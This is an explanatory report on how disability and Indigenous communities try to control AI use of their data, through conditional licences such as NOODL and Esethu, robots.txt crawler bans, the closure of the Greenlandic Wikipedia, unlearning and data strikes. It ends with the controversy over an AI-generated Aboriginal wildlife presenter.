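| Visual impairment, Kenya | Research, AI training and testing, accessibility, socially beneficial products | Remixing or modification, defamation, pornography, surveillance, claims of exclusive ownership, use without credit |
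| Dwarfism, Global South | Media, research, education, AI development; perhaps commercial use | Defamation, pornography, surveillance, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, privacy violations, re-identification |
| Dwarfism, United States | Fair inclusion in depictions of disability and diversity | Media, for-profit organisations, and any pharmaceutical or entertainment setting |

Many of the Kenyan organisation's members are children, and people had previously turned photographs of disabled people into memes. Its lead might accept a photograph in a newspaper but not on social media. The American organisation has long refused to let companies use its material to market treatments for dwarfism. In its licence, it states that members "do not wish to be altered or changed", and the entertainment clause lists wrestling, circus acts and costumed characters. The pharmaceutical clause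 also covers medical research, which some members may well want. Members can still join medical studies, but nobody may use the organisation's photographs for them.

Some of these clauses contradict the licence they modify. CC BY-SA allows commercial use, but the American organisation bars for-profit companies, which would keep its photographs out of Microsoft's own products unless the company has a separate agreement. The Kenyan licence permits AI training but forbids modification, although developers normally crop and resize photographs before training on them. *Open but Incompatible* (Van Gassen, 2026) describes a similar problem with African text collections, where a standard ban on adaptations also forbids tokenisation, the splitting of text into the fragments that a language model processes. A lawyer could probably fix the wording. Creative Commons has standard licences that bar commercial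 use or adaptation, but the worksheet did not offer them as starting points.

### Disagreements inside the organisations

The interviews also show how hard it can be for an organisation to speak for its members. In the American organisation, an elected board decides by majority vote whether to join a major outside project. When its leaders expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected publicly and others filed complaints. The organisation put some people on probation, a few of whom were only starting to return five years later, and stopped selling one company's products. Choksi and colleagues found that these experiences affect how openly leaders discuss sensitive subjects with members, including sharing data for AI. If so, leaders may avoid consulting members about data sharing, even though that decision most needs their agreement.

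The American board has also struggled to control the organisation's own data. A volunteer committee that runs the annual conference moved registrations to a separate website, where the board could not see them. In Kenya, an outside contractor approached children's families directly instead of going through the organisation, which now requires all members to take training on rights and law.

The dwarfism organisation in the Global South typically asks for consent in a WhatsApp group, where everyone can see who has agreed. This is quick and transparent, but members may find it hard to refuse in front of the group. In the study, one project lead per organisation made the licensing choices, and two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. The American lead worried about leading the community "astray". Choksi and colleagues suggest wider deliberation in future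 studies, which seems necessary before anyone treats such a licence as a community's decision.

The leads also doubted that users would obey the terms. The Kenyan lead asked whether they were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether the owner or Hugging Face had to check. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that a licence provides no monitoring, and they did not track the three licences afterwards.

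Compliance will probably depend on the user. A drug company has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so the American organisation's ban might deter it without a lawsuit. Someone who makes sexual images under a false name will not read the licence, and can probably make them without these 400 photographs.

### An African licence with two sets of terms

Okorie and Omino (2025), legal scholars in South Africa and Kenya, argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that identical licence terms are unfair when users have very different resources. They illustrate this with a story based on conversations with African researchers. In the story, a group builds a dataset in 20 languages, and its funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company then uses the dataset to make a translation tool that the schools and start-ups that helped create the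 data cannot afford.

They also draw on *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law must account for its different effect on people who cannot read print. By analogy, permission to download a dataset does not give a university group in Kenya and a company with its own data centres equal access to it.

Okorie, Omino and colleagues wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in 2024. Users in developing countries pay nothing but must share any adaptation under the same licence. Users elsewhere must also give the dataset's provider a benefit before they start. The provider chooses the benefit, which can be money, computing power, training or a joint project. In *NOODL*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) explains that the licence counts a country as developing if the World Bank does not class it as high-income.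 This left Chinese companies exempt from providing a benefit, as Tarkowski points out, although some are among the largest in AI. If a country loses its developing status, its users have five years to comply, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

Accounts of the commercial terms differ. Tarkowski finds no general limit on commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data, but only outside Africa and other developing countries. On that reading, a start-up in Kisumu could sell a speech app for Dholuo, a Kenyan language, in London but not in Kenya. That seems to defeat much of the licence's purpose, and a small company would want the point settled before investing in a product.

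### DhoNam and other NOODL datasets

The best-documented use of NOODL is DhoNam, a collection of Dholuo speech released in December 2025. It contains about 51 hours of sentences read aloud by 59 adults. According to the dataset's web page, *DhoNam* (Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 2025), representatives of the language community learned about several licences in workshops and helped choose NOODL. In addition to this community consent, the speakers consented individually after learning which licence would apply.

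The page is less strict than NOODL about benefits but stricter about how the recordings are used. It says only that users from developed countries "are encouraged" to form partnerships that bring benefits, such as scholarships or translation tools, whereas NOODL requires a benefit. It forbids users to re-share the recordings, which NOODL allows on certain terms. It also forbids them to clone a speaker's voice or train models that imitate the speakers, yet it lists text-to-speech training among the intended uses. A careful company could not easily tell from the page what benefits it had to provide or what it was allowed to build.

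More than one dataset uses the NOODL licence, although Tarkowski described it in April 2026 as having only one. *Mafoko* (2025) presents a collection of South African terminology under NOODL. The Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts DhoNam, lists 2,154 lines of translation between Mada and French, also under NOODL.

### Esethu and where the fees go

Lelapa AI, a South African company, worked with the speech-data firm Way With Words on a narrower alternative, the Esethu licence. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents the licence, which lets anyone use a dataset for research or other non-commercial purposes. Commercial users need a separate licence. African companies get this licence free, and others must pay for it.

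| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| University in Africa | Free | Free for non-commercial use |
| Company in Africa | Free, but accounts differ on where it may sell | Free, with a commercial licence |
| Company in a middle-income country outside Africa | Same terms as an African company | Pays a fee |
| University in a high-income country | Owes the provider a benefit | Free for non-commercial use |
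| Company in a high-income country | Owes the provider a benefit | Pays a fee |

Under Esethu, a company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. A start-up that operates in Lagos but registers in the United States to attract investors would have to rely on the shareholding test, and could fail it after selling enough shares.

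The commercial agreement says that all proceeds must pay for more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, another African language. Speakers therefore benefit from paid recording work and perhaps better software, but they receive no share of the fees. The people who compiled the data remain its stewards. Rajab and colleagues say ownership stays with the language community, but it is hard to see how isiXhosa speakers in general would take part in decisions under this agreement.

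The first Esethu dataset has ten hours of isiXhosa read by eight paid speakers. Further training on it reduced the word error rate of an open speech recogniser from Meta from 35.6% to 31.0%, though the test was only 40 minutes of speech by two people. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year. They assume monthly revenue that starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. Over twelve months this gives

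3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) ≈ 16%

of the original cost, which would buy fewer than two more hours at the original price. The projection must depend on something else, such as far cheaper recording, and it should not count as evidence that the model can support itself.

### Whether anyone has paid

There seems to be no public record of anyone paying a fee, providing a benefit or being refused under NOODL or Esethu. Both licences are new, and companies may negotiate privately. Tarkowski, writing about NOODL, still treated it as an open question whether benefit-sharing could be enforced.

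The more basic difficulty is that a company can often get similar data elsewhere for free. The platform that hosts DhoNam also offers Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, which has 120 hours of Dholuo under CC0, although reviewers have validated only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces another openly licensed collection that includes Dholuo. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) describes African Next Voices, which covers 9,000 hours in 18 languages, including Dholuo, and received a $2.2 million grant. If the grant covered the whole cost, each hour cost about $244, and a company could replace all of DhoNam for roughly $12,500 at that rate. No company would pay much more than that for a licence unless the recordings were unusually good or it valued the community's goodwill.

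### Whether a licence with conditions is open

Many supporters of open data object to such licences even when they work. The Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software, forbids licences from discriminating against any person or group or restricting the fields in which people use a work. NOODL distinguishes users by country, and the American dwarfism organisation's licence excludes whole industries, so neither would qualify. For data, *Licensing Open Data in Developing Countries* (2015) describes a similar ideal of liberal terms with minimal restrictions.

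The rule exists so that people who download open-source software don't have to prove where they live or ask whether their work counts as entertainment, and can combine the software with other work more easily. Conditions make combination harder. Van Gassen points out that nobody may publish a dataset that combines CC BY-SA material with material under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use. African researchers often need to combine small collections because no single one is large enough. If every language community writes its own licence, the people each community most wants to help may spend their time comparing terms.

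Tarkowski argues that NOODL is still open because anybody can obtain the data and the terms are standard. NOODL is not open under the established definitions, but the dispute is partly about what the word "open" means. Creative Commons itself once offered a *Developing Nations 2.0* licence, which is listed as proprietary in a database of licences. In its more recent post *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026), Creative Commons asks how openness must change to stay just. It reports that participants in the discussions behind the post were concerned that CC BY and CC0 sometimes enable extraction.

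Some data may also go unreleased without a conditional licence. Rajab and colleagues mention a team that translated more than 5,000 sentences from Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but did not publish them because no licence would have benefited the people who created the data. A researcher would be better off with those sentences under NOODL than without them.

### What copyright and contracts cover

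A licence gives permission for something that would otherwise be unlawful, so its conditions have no force over uses the law already allows. Copyright protects a particular recording, photograph or text, but generally not facts, a style or the sound of a voice. The *Open Use of Data Agreement v1.0*, a standard data licence, accordingly leaves people free to use any part of the data that is in the public domain. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, not the person in it, so a disability organisation must get the photographers' agreement before it can license their pictures.

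Copyright may not restrict training either. American courts have accepted some training on copyrighted books as fair use. European Union law lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, even if the owner objects. In such cases a developer could train on the Kenyan organisation's photographs without relying on its licence, and so without accepting its conditions.

A contract can forbid voice cloning or require payment whether or not copyright covers the use, but it binds only those who accept it. Suppose a student downloads DhoNam, agrees to the terms, then breaks them by posting a copy on another site. A company that finds that copy hasn't agreed to the terms. The Maseno Centre could sue the student, who probably couldn't pay damages, or sue the company for copyright infringement, which again raises the question of whether copyright covers training.

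Licence violations are also hard to detect, because developers rarely publish their training data. Okorie and Omino concede that the owner of a public dataset may be unable to trace infringers, let alone take action against them. They propose that governments set a standard for how all AI developers use other people's datasets. Such a law would bind companies that never accepted a licence, but each country would have to pass and enforce its own.

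### After a model is published

Even a developer who follows a dataset's terms can make them ineffective by publishing a model trained on it. Lelapa AI published the speech recognisers it had trained on the isiXhosa recordings. A foreign company that uses one gets part of the value of the recordings without downloading them. It has no obligations under the data licence, though the model may have terms of its own. It is unsettled whether a share-alike condition on data extends to a model trained on it.

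Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), first proposed in 2018, ban particular harmful uses of a model, and many require users to pass the bans on with any copy or modified version. BLOOM, a large language model from an international research project, has a licence of this kind. Choksi and colleagues note that organisations using some of these licences have to work through dense, pre-written legal documents, whereas their own worksheet covers one clause at a time in plain language. They also cite critics who doubt that ethical licences restrain people willing to ignore them.

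Nobody can recall an open-weight model. A company that runs a model as an online service can close an abusive customer's account or withdraw the model. Once it has published the parameters, it can end a user's legal permission, but the copy on the user's computer will still work. Unlearning does not solve this, because a corrected model does not replace the copies people already have. NOODL is also irrevocable for users who keep to its terms, so a community that regrets a release cannot withdraw those users' permission. Te Hiku can at least rewrite its terms and stop serving someone.

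### The case for open release

Open release lets outsiders find mistakes. Because the standard Māori speech test was public, Te Hiku's researchers could show that it contained bad grammar and mispronunciations. Outsiders can't check Te Hiku's own test as easily. Similarly, a blind person who disagrees with an organisation's idea of good representation can examine a public dataset of disability images and explain what is missing.

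Restrictions can also hurt people with little money. A large company can pay someone to negotiate access, or record its own speech, but a student in Lusaka may give up after two unanswered emails. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a South African speech dataset, notes that limits on access already impede many researchers in low- and middle-income countries. The paper releases its data under CC BY, which requires only credit, but concedes that such licences often fail to protect local control. NOODL and Esethu reduce the burden on people with little money by charging local users nothing, though those users still have to work out the terms.

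Open models also make people less dependent on large firms. The isiXhosa team began with a recogniser that Meta had published, and could hardly have built its own from ten hours of speech. If Meta had kept the recogniser private, the team would have had to rent it as a service or do without. A company can raise the price of a service or discontinue it, but the university can keep running a published model on its own computer.

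Okorie and Omino would answer, as Te Hiku does, that large firms still gain more from open data. They may be right, but restricting the data does not give the start-up computers or engineers. NOODL's benefit-sharing clause could provide them if somebody complied with it. A community that wants good speech recognition as soon as possible could reasonably prefer open release, whereas one that mainly fears ridicule or abuse has much less to gain from it.

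### Gated and staged access

Some arrangements between full release and complete refusal meet particular objections. Hugging Face lets a dataset's owner require people to register and request access, and the Mozilla Data Collective lets owners control who uses their data. Harvard Law School Library has experimented with gated access even to public domain material.

| Arrangement | Objection it meets | What it leaves unsolved |
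|---|---|---|
| Users identify themselves and accept terms before downloading | A contract binds only those who accept it | Leaked copies |
| Quick approval and no fee for local or poorer users | Restrictions exclude researchers with little money | Deciding who qualifies |
| A public sample and full description, with the rest on request | Outsiders cannot scrutinise closed data | Faults outside the sample |
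| Users run programs on the owner's computers and take away only results | Nobody can recall copied data | The cost of the computers, and models that users take away |
| Release in stages, starting with testers from the community | Nobody can recall a published model | Harms that appear only after wide release |
| An online service instead of published parameters | Nobody can recall a published model | Dependence on whoever runs the service |

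None of these licences would satisfy the Open Source Definition. They also need staff to read applications and notice when users break the terms. Choksi and colleagues suggest that platforms take on some of this work by logging access, handling requests to remove data and working with intermediaries that can help enforce a community's terms. Funders could also pay for this work and stop requiring open release. The American project lead repeatedly asked whether people would still need the organisation's explicit permission to get the photographs. Registration on Hugging Face could have provided a way to grant that permission, if the contract allowed it.

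## Withdrawing a community's data from AI training

A licence sets terms before anyone downloads the data, but many communities decide to refuse only after their stories, recordings or photographs have been on the web for years. They can then try to keep new collectors out, close the source, or ask a developer to remove the material from a finished model.

### Blocking crawlers

AI developers gather web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find. A site owner can list rules for crawlers in the site's robots.txt file. For example, "User-agent: GPTBot" followed by "Disallow: /" disallows OpenAI's training crawler from the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler, and a folder name after the slash limits it to that folder. Crawlers that follow this convention, which dates from 1994, read the file first and skip whatever the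 rules exclude, but the file can't block a crawler that ignores it.

Blocking only AI training requires knowing which crawlers to block, because one company may run several. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, while ChatGPT-User fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it. In the sample examined in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1% of robots.txt files had only rules that applied to all crawlers. A site that blocks all crawlers also disappears from search engines, which is a serious problem for a language school that wants learners to find it. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment to replace robots.txt, reports that, according to the internet company Cloudflare, small sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability.

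Only a website's operator can edit its robots.txt file, so a community whose photographs are on a museum's website has to persuade the museum to edit the file.

In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI datasets, examined three large collections of web text. In April 2023, hardly any of this text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. A year later, according to *terms.txt*, restrictions covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Publishers were probably responsible for most of these restrictions. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) lists the blocked sites that supplied the most documents to a similar collection, and they mainly cover news, science and technology, and health.

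### Which crawlers comply

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers followed robots.txt on a busy website at their own institution, Duke University. In early 2025 they posted four versions of the file for two weeks each. One version left a single folder open to most crawlers, and the strictest allowed requests only for robots.txt itself. They counted how many of each crawler's requests stayed within the rules.

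| Crawler | Operator and purpose | Requests within the rules, one folder open | Requests within the rules, full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training data | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training data | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training data | 0% | 2.8% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, pages requested by users | 13.1% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | 90.0% | 20.2% |
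| Applebot | Apple, AI search | 44.4% | 4.3% |

ByteDance and Perplexity had not promised to respect robots.txt. Apple had, but its crawler still complied poorly with the full ban. A community may want to close only part of a site, such as an archive's recordings of ceremonies, while leaving its language lessons open. On these figures, OpenAI's GPTBot would have respected a ban on the whole site but not one covering only the recordings.

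Some of the low scores may have an innocent explanation. Of the 47 crawlers in the full-ban test, 15 never checked robots.txt during the two weeks, and on other sites fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and AI assistants checked it again within a week, so some may have been following an old copy. The test also identified crawlers by the names they gave, which anyone can fake. An impostor could make a compliant company appear to break the ban. A dishonest collector could also avoid the ban by using the name of Google's crawler or one of the seven others that the Duke site exempted. Programs that drive an ordinary web browser, which usually give no crawler name, complied with the full ban in about 1% of requests.

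Kim and colleagues describe an earlier and much smaller study, which found that six of seven AI crawlers had promised to respect robots.txt and did so. Bytespider was again the exception. A community can therefore expect a full ban to keep out some of the best-known developers' training crawlers, but it has no such assurance about a company that has made no promise or a contractor who collects text under another name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) notes that some legal writers think ignoring robots.txt could have legal consequences, but a small archive would first have to find out who had ignored the file.

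### Copies made before the ban

Blocking a crawler does not remove pages it has already copied. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, follows robots.txt when it crawls but keeps the pages it collected earlier, some from as far back as 2008. If a tribal newspaper blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2024, the archive could still contain fifteen years of its articles.

Developers can apply a later refusal to text they have already collected. Fan and colleagues took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every document from a site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, whatever the site's rules had been when the document was collected. This removed 8% of the text. Some of the withdrawn writing remained through copies on other sites. The share of documents that had a long passage in common with *New York Times* articles fell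 from 0.354% to 0.267%. In many of the remaining cases the team checked by hand, someone else had republished the article.

A community's stories probably spread in the same way. Even if the community closes its own website, a travel blog that quoted three of its legends stays in the collection unless the blogger also objects.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Closing a source removes it for everyone, including those whose crawlers ignore rules. On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the edition in Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Over two decades only one or two Greenlanders had contributed, and most of the articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled the site with text from experimental translation programs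 and later from AI tools such as Google Translate, and the one active administrator had to keep finding and deleting it. The committee feared this nonsense would misrepresent the language.

Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an account of how the Greenlandic language has been marginalised, describes encyclopedia articles by non-speakers that contain grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the encyclopedia, found that many pages looked plausible only to people who could not read them. Such pages are particularly dangerous as training data because a developer without Greenlandic speakers on staff cannot spot the errors either. So little Greenlandic text is online that an encyclopedia may also be a large part of what a model learns the language from. The model can then repeat the encyclopedia's errors in machine translations, which people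 post as new articles.

The closure should interrupt that cycle at one point, but it will not remove the articles from datasets that developers have already downloaded. The committee also wanted any remaining content moved to the Incubator, Wikimedia's public site for trial editions, for possible future use. This makes sense for a Greenlander who wants to start again, but it would keep the content online, where crawlers can still read it.

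It is also doubtful whether this counts as a community's refusal. The international committee closed the site largely because Greenlanders had stayed away from it. It mentioned a "seemingly negative attitude towards the project in Greenland", but gave no sign that any Greenlandic institution had made the decision. Greenlanders may well approve of the closure, and local writers lost little because so few of them contributed. A people with an active edition would have more to lose, and its writers might not agree to close it.

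### Unlearning

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This produces the model the developer would have had if the community had refused before training. But retraining costs about as much as the original training, and only someone with the rest of the data can do it, so users could not retrain Whisper without its Māori audio.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model instead, which takes far less computation. One common method reverses the usual training on the unwanted passages, so that each adjustment makes the model less likely to produce them, while also training on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because no particular parameter holds a particular document, so nobody can check directly that the document is gone.

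*Class Clown* (2020), an early paper on removing items from an image classifier, tested removal with a membership inference attack. An attacker takes a collection of pictures and tries to tell which half the developer trained on. The method passes if the attacker can no longer identify the removed pictures as training data. The paper also addresses the loss of accuracy that can follow when many pictures are removed one after another. The developer trains the classifier a little more to correct this, then has to make sure that the removed pictures stay removed.

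Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because developers and users often train them further for new purposes. An approximate method may suppress a model's answers about a ceremony without removing everything the model learned about it. Further training on related text could then bring the answers back, even if that text never mentions the ceremony. A developer who promises unlearning should therefore repeat the tests after each round of further training and let someone from the community choose the questions.

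Even if a community's data is removed completely, a model may still learn the knowledge it contains. Fan and colleagues trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the sites that had opted out, and then trained another that also excluded 1,158 news publishers. The model without news did no worse on questions about political claims and about facts that had changed over time, where newspapers ought to help. The team thinks republished articles and other sources filled the gap. When they gave the models the openings of *New York Times* articles, the longest matching stretch of text was on average only about 8% shorter for the model trained without the opted-out sites. Models this small memorise little, so many of the matches may be stock phrases.

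These results apply to a request like "make the model stop describing our snake dance". Retraining without the Passamaquoddy recording would not stop the descriptions while Fewkes's published account remained in the data. It would, however, fully address a complaint that the company had used the Tribe's recording without permission.

Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete whole models, which is more drastic than unlearning. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photographs and the face-recognition models trained on them, as Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Data Leverage*. Deleting a model completely removes the influence of the disputed data, but it also removes everyone else's contribution. If one community objects to a model with hundreds of millions of users, a regulator will hesitate to order its deletion.

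### Storage, circulation and learning

Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, explain why a community can have much control over its data but very little over a model. They write about artists and distinguish three layers. *Storage* covers where the files are and who can reach them. *Circulation* covers the terms on which the files move, including credit, payment and the right to withdraw them. *Learning* covers who may train a model, on what data and under what conditions, and who then holds, changes and governs it.

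Artists have working institutions for storing and circulating their work. The TRANSFER Data Trust, for example, is a cooperative that artists formed after a gallery dissolved in 2023. Each studio keeps its own archive, with backup copies at other members' studios, and members vote every quarter on who looks after the combined archive. A member can withdraw a work from the archive, but has no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model trained on it.

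Consent to training does not fill this gap. For an exhibition called *The Call*, fifteen British choirs helped make a dataset specifically for training AI. The choirs agreed to the training, and the project had a data steward and legal advisers. But the choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting models, on what terms the models circulate, or what happens to them after the exhibition closes. They reached the second stage of the ladder of participation described by Ajmani and colleagues, in which a person must first be informed, then be able to consent, and finally have agency, meaning the capacity to shape what comes out of taking part.

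Keeping the data on a community's own server does not solve the problem either. In federated learning, each phone or computer trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. Google trains its phone keyboard this way. A company could offer the same arrangement to a people that refuses to hand over its recordings, and truthfully promise that no recording would leave the community's server. The company would still end up with a model of the language and the right to decide who used it. The promise would not address Te Hiku's reason for holding its recordings, which is to ensure that Māori benefit from them.

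In principle, a contract could cover the learning layer. The choirs might have asked for a vote on each new use, or for the models to be deleted on a fixed date. Such terms are easier to carry out with fifteen known contributors than with a scrape of the web, because the developer can tell whose singing is in the dataset and can perhaps afford to retrain without one choir. It would be harder to decide how much say the choirs should have relative to the artists and engineers who also made the model. Perry and colleagues leave withdrawal after training as an open problem and ask what anyone could honestly promise. A community that wants to keep the option should at least be wary of CC Signals, a Creative Commons proposal that lets contributors ask for any model trained on their work to be released openly, because nobody can recall a model once it has been released that way.

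### When withdrawal makes the picture worse

If a developer complies fully and removes everything a people wrote, the model's descriptions of that people may get worse. In a hypothetical training set of 100 documents about the people, members wrote 20, one of which carries a particular stereotype, and outsiders wrote 80, 40 of which carry it. Removing the members' documents raises the share that carry the stereotype from 41% to 50%.

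| | Documents | With the stereotype | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by members | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Written by outsiders | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| All, before withdrawal | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| All, after members withdraw | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The withdrawal raises the stereotyped share from 41% to 50%, because the members took out 19 documents without the stereotype and only one with it. The share will rise whenever members' writing contains the stereotype less often than outsiders' writing does. The size of the rise depends on how much members wrote. If they had written only two of the 100 documents, neither with the stereotype, and half of the outsiders' 98 documents had contained it, the share would have risen from 49% to 50%, too little for anyone to notice.

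Writing more has the opposite effect. If members added 20 documents with the same low rate of stereotyping, the share would fall from 41% to 35%. To get it down to 25% they would have to add 80, four times as many as they had already written, since

(41 + 4) / (100 + 80) = 25%.

All this assumes that the model's output follows the shares in its data, so that a model trained on the original set would use the stereotype in about 41 of every 100 descriptions. Real models can use it more or less often than that. If a developer sets a model always to choose the likelier of two continuations, a stereotype in 41% of the documents might never appear, while one in 60% might appear every time. Developers also filter their data, give some sources more weight, and train models on people's ratings. Raters who mark stereotypes down could make them rare in the output even if they are common in the data.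 A question in the people's own language may draw mostly on what members wrote, in which case their withdrawal would increase the stereotype's use by far more than nine percentage points.

The example is therefore a reason for caution, not a forecast. It also assumes that members care mainly about how the model depicts them. Some will want a funeral song removed from the data however that changes the average description, much as the Nuu-chah-nulth destroyed blood that might still have been useful for arthritis research. The Greenlandic Wikipedia is the opposite case. Outsiders wrote most of its text, and the text was bad, so a developer who leaves it out should get a model that writes better Greenlandic.

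### Data strikes

A community might also withdraw its data to pressure a company. People withhold or delete data, leaving the company with less to train or run its systems on, until it changes its practices. Vincent and colleagues call this a data strike. Reddit moderators did something similar when they closed their forums over Reddit's AI deals.

The main obstacle to a data strike is diminishing returns. A model improves a great deal from its first thousand examples of something but hardly at all from its ten-millionth, so a small strike removes only the least useful data. The size at which a strike begins to hurt depends on the task and on how much data the company has to spare. Vincent and colleagues cite research in which data from about 20% of a system's users was enough to give a competitor around 80% of the best possible performance. If the same relationship held and the strikers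 were typical users, a company could lose four-fifths of its users' data and keep most of its system's performance.

Fan and colleagues found a similar result for language models. Removing the opted-out sites and then the news publishers cut the available text by about 12%. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 42.5% with all the data, 42.8% without the opted-out sites, and 42.6% without either. Each model still trained on 100 billion tokens, because enough other text remained to replace what was removed. Larger models may respond differently, but the removal covered more than a thousand news publishers, a far larger bloc than almost any community could organise.

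Specialised data gave the strikers slightly more power. The team took a model trained on much more text, with the opted-out sites excluded, and added the blocked medical sites back for the last stage of training. Its score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on a mixture of health and science claims rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. Medical knowledge is harder to replace from the rest of the web than news is. Organisers can therefore aim a strike at one ability, or recruit the people who contribute most.

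Communities with small languages seem best placed to strike, because a few hundred hours of transcribed speech may be most of what exists. Withholding those recordings can make a model clearly worse in that language, as Te Hiku's refusal probably did to Whisper's Māori. But this does not necessarily hurt the company. A firm that earns almost nothing from Greenlandic can tolerate a model that handles it badly, and if the firm comes to care, it can pay for new recordings, as funders have for Dholuo. Vincent and colleagues expect a strike to affect its participants most. Speakers of a small language would be left with worse dictation and translation, while the service for English speakers stayed the same.

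Organising is hard too. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to the decades of collective action that won labour rights, and notes that some companies now revise their terms of service to force users to consent to training. A member who wants to join a strike may then have to leave the platform their family uses to keep in touch.

Small groups can do more damage by supplying bad data than by withholding good data. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which altering less than 1% of a training set changed how a classifier behaved. Such poisoning may be illegal. It is also a poor fit for a community worried about how models depict it, because flooding the web with nonsense in its own language would deliberately repeat the harm that machine translation did to the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

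Vincent and colleagues think it is more promising for small groups to give their data to a developer they prefer than to withdraw it from others. Because data has diminishing returns, each contribution helps a newcomer with little data a great deal. Te Hiku's volunteers gave it enough speech to build a recogniser, but if the same people had deleted their posts, it would hardly have affected a large company.

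## AI-generated Aboriginal characters and control over depiction

In December 2025 an AI-generated Aboriginal wildlife presenter called Jarren began to appear in short videos on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, under the name Bush Legend. Keagan Mason, a content creator living in New Zealand, had generated both him and the animals. Jarren stood on red dirt beside snakes and crocodiles, in khaki or in body paint, and many viewers took him for a real person. The Aboriginal scholars and lawyers who objected in January 2026 did so because of what the videos showed, and were not mainly asking a developer to remove anything from its training data. The licences, labels and crawler bans that communities have tried give them no say over what such videos show.

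### Bush Legend

The pages had 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok, according to *No Mob, No Country*, which Te Ao Māori News republished from the Australian Indigenous broadcaster NITV. Mason invited followers to subscribe for $2.99 a month. He had previously run Nec Minnit News, in which AI-generated Māori presenters delivered invented news stories, according to Guenzler's (2026) *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*.

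Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer who specialises in Indigenous cultural property, told NITV that the character "takes space from real First Nations voices". In 9News' *Jarren is hailed the 'Indigenous Steve Irwin'*, she added that the page goes against protocols about who can speak for Country, an Aboriginal people's land and everything connected with it. Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University, calls the character "AI Blakface" in an essay republished as Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*. She asks why Mason insisted on the likeness of an Aboriginal man if the videos are only about animals. She had also read comments that praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people. Aboriginal people read these comments, which do Mason no harm.

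Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media told the New Zealand Herald that non-Indigenous people who develop Indigenous content must work with Indigenous people, and that good intentions do not make it "their story to tell". Damian Duffy, a non-Indigenous nature guide, complained partly because he thought the videos might encourage people to handle venomous animals.

A prominent AI label on every video would address the complaint that viewers are deceived, but not Worrell's and Janke's objection to an outsider inventing an Aboriginal expert who answers to no community. Reconciliation SA's *Beyond appropriation* argues that such accounts occupy space that could support Aboriginal people telling their own stories. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many of Jarren's viewers would otherwise have watched a real ranger. A label might not free much space for Aboriginal presenters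 either, if viewers liked Jarren enough to keep watching.

### Mason's reply and the platforms' response

Mason told the Herald that his characters do not represent "any specific individual, culture or community" and that he had always clearly labelled the content as digitally created, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026). Australian reports had described him as South African, but he told the Herald that he was a New Zealander and had lived in New Zealand for over 30 years. He also had Jarren reply to the critics on video, so Aboriginal critics heard an Aboriginal-looking character dismiss their objection. Jarren said that he was not there to represent any culture or group, and that people who disliked the channel should "scroll and move on".

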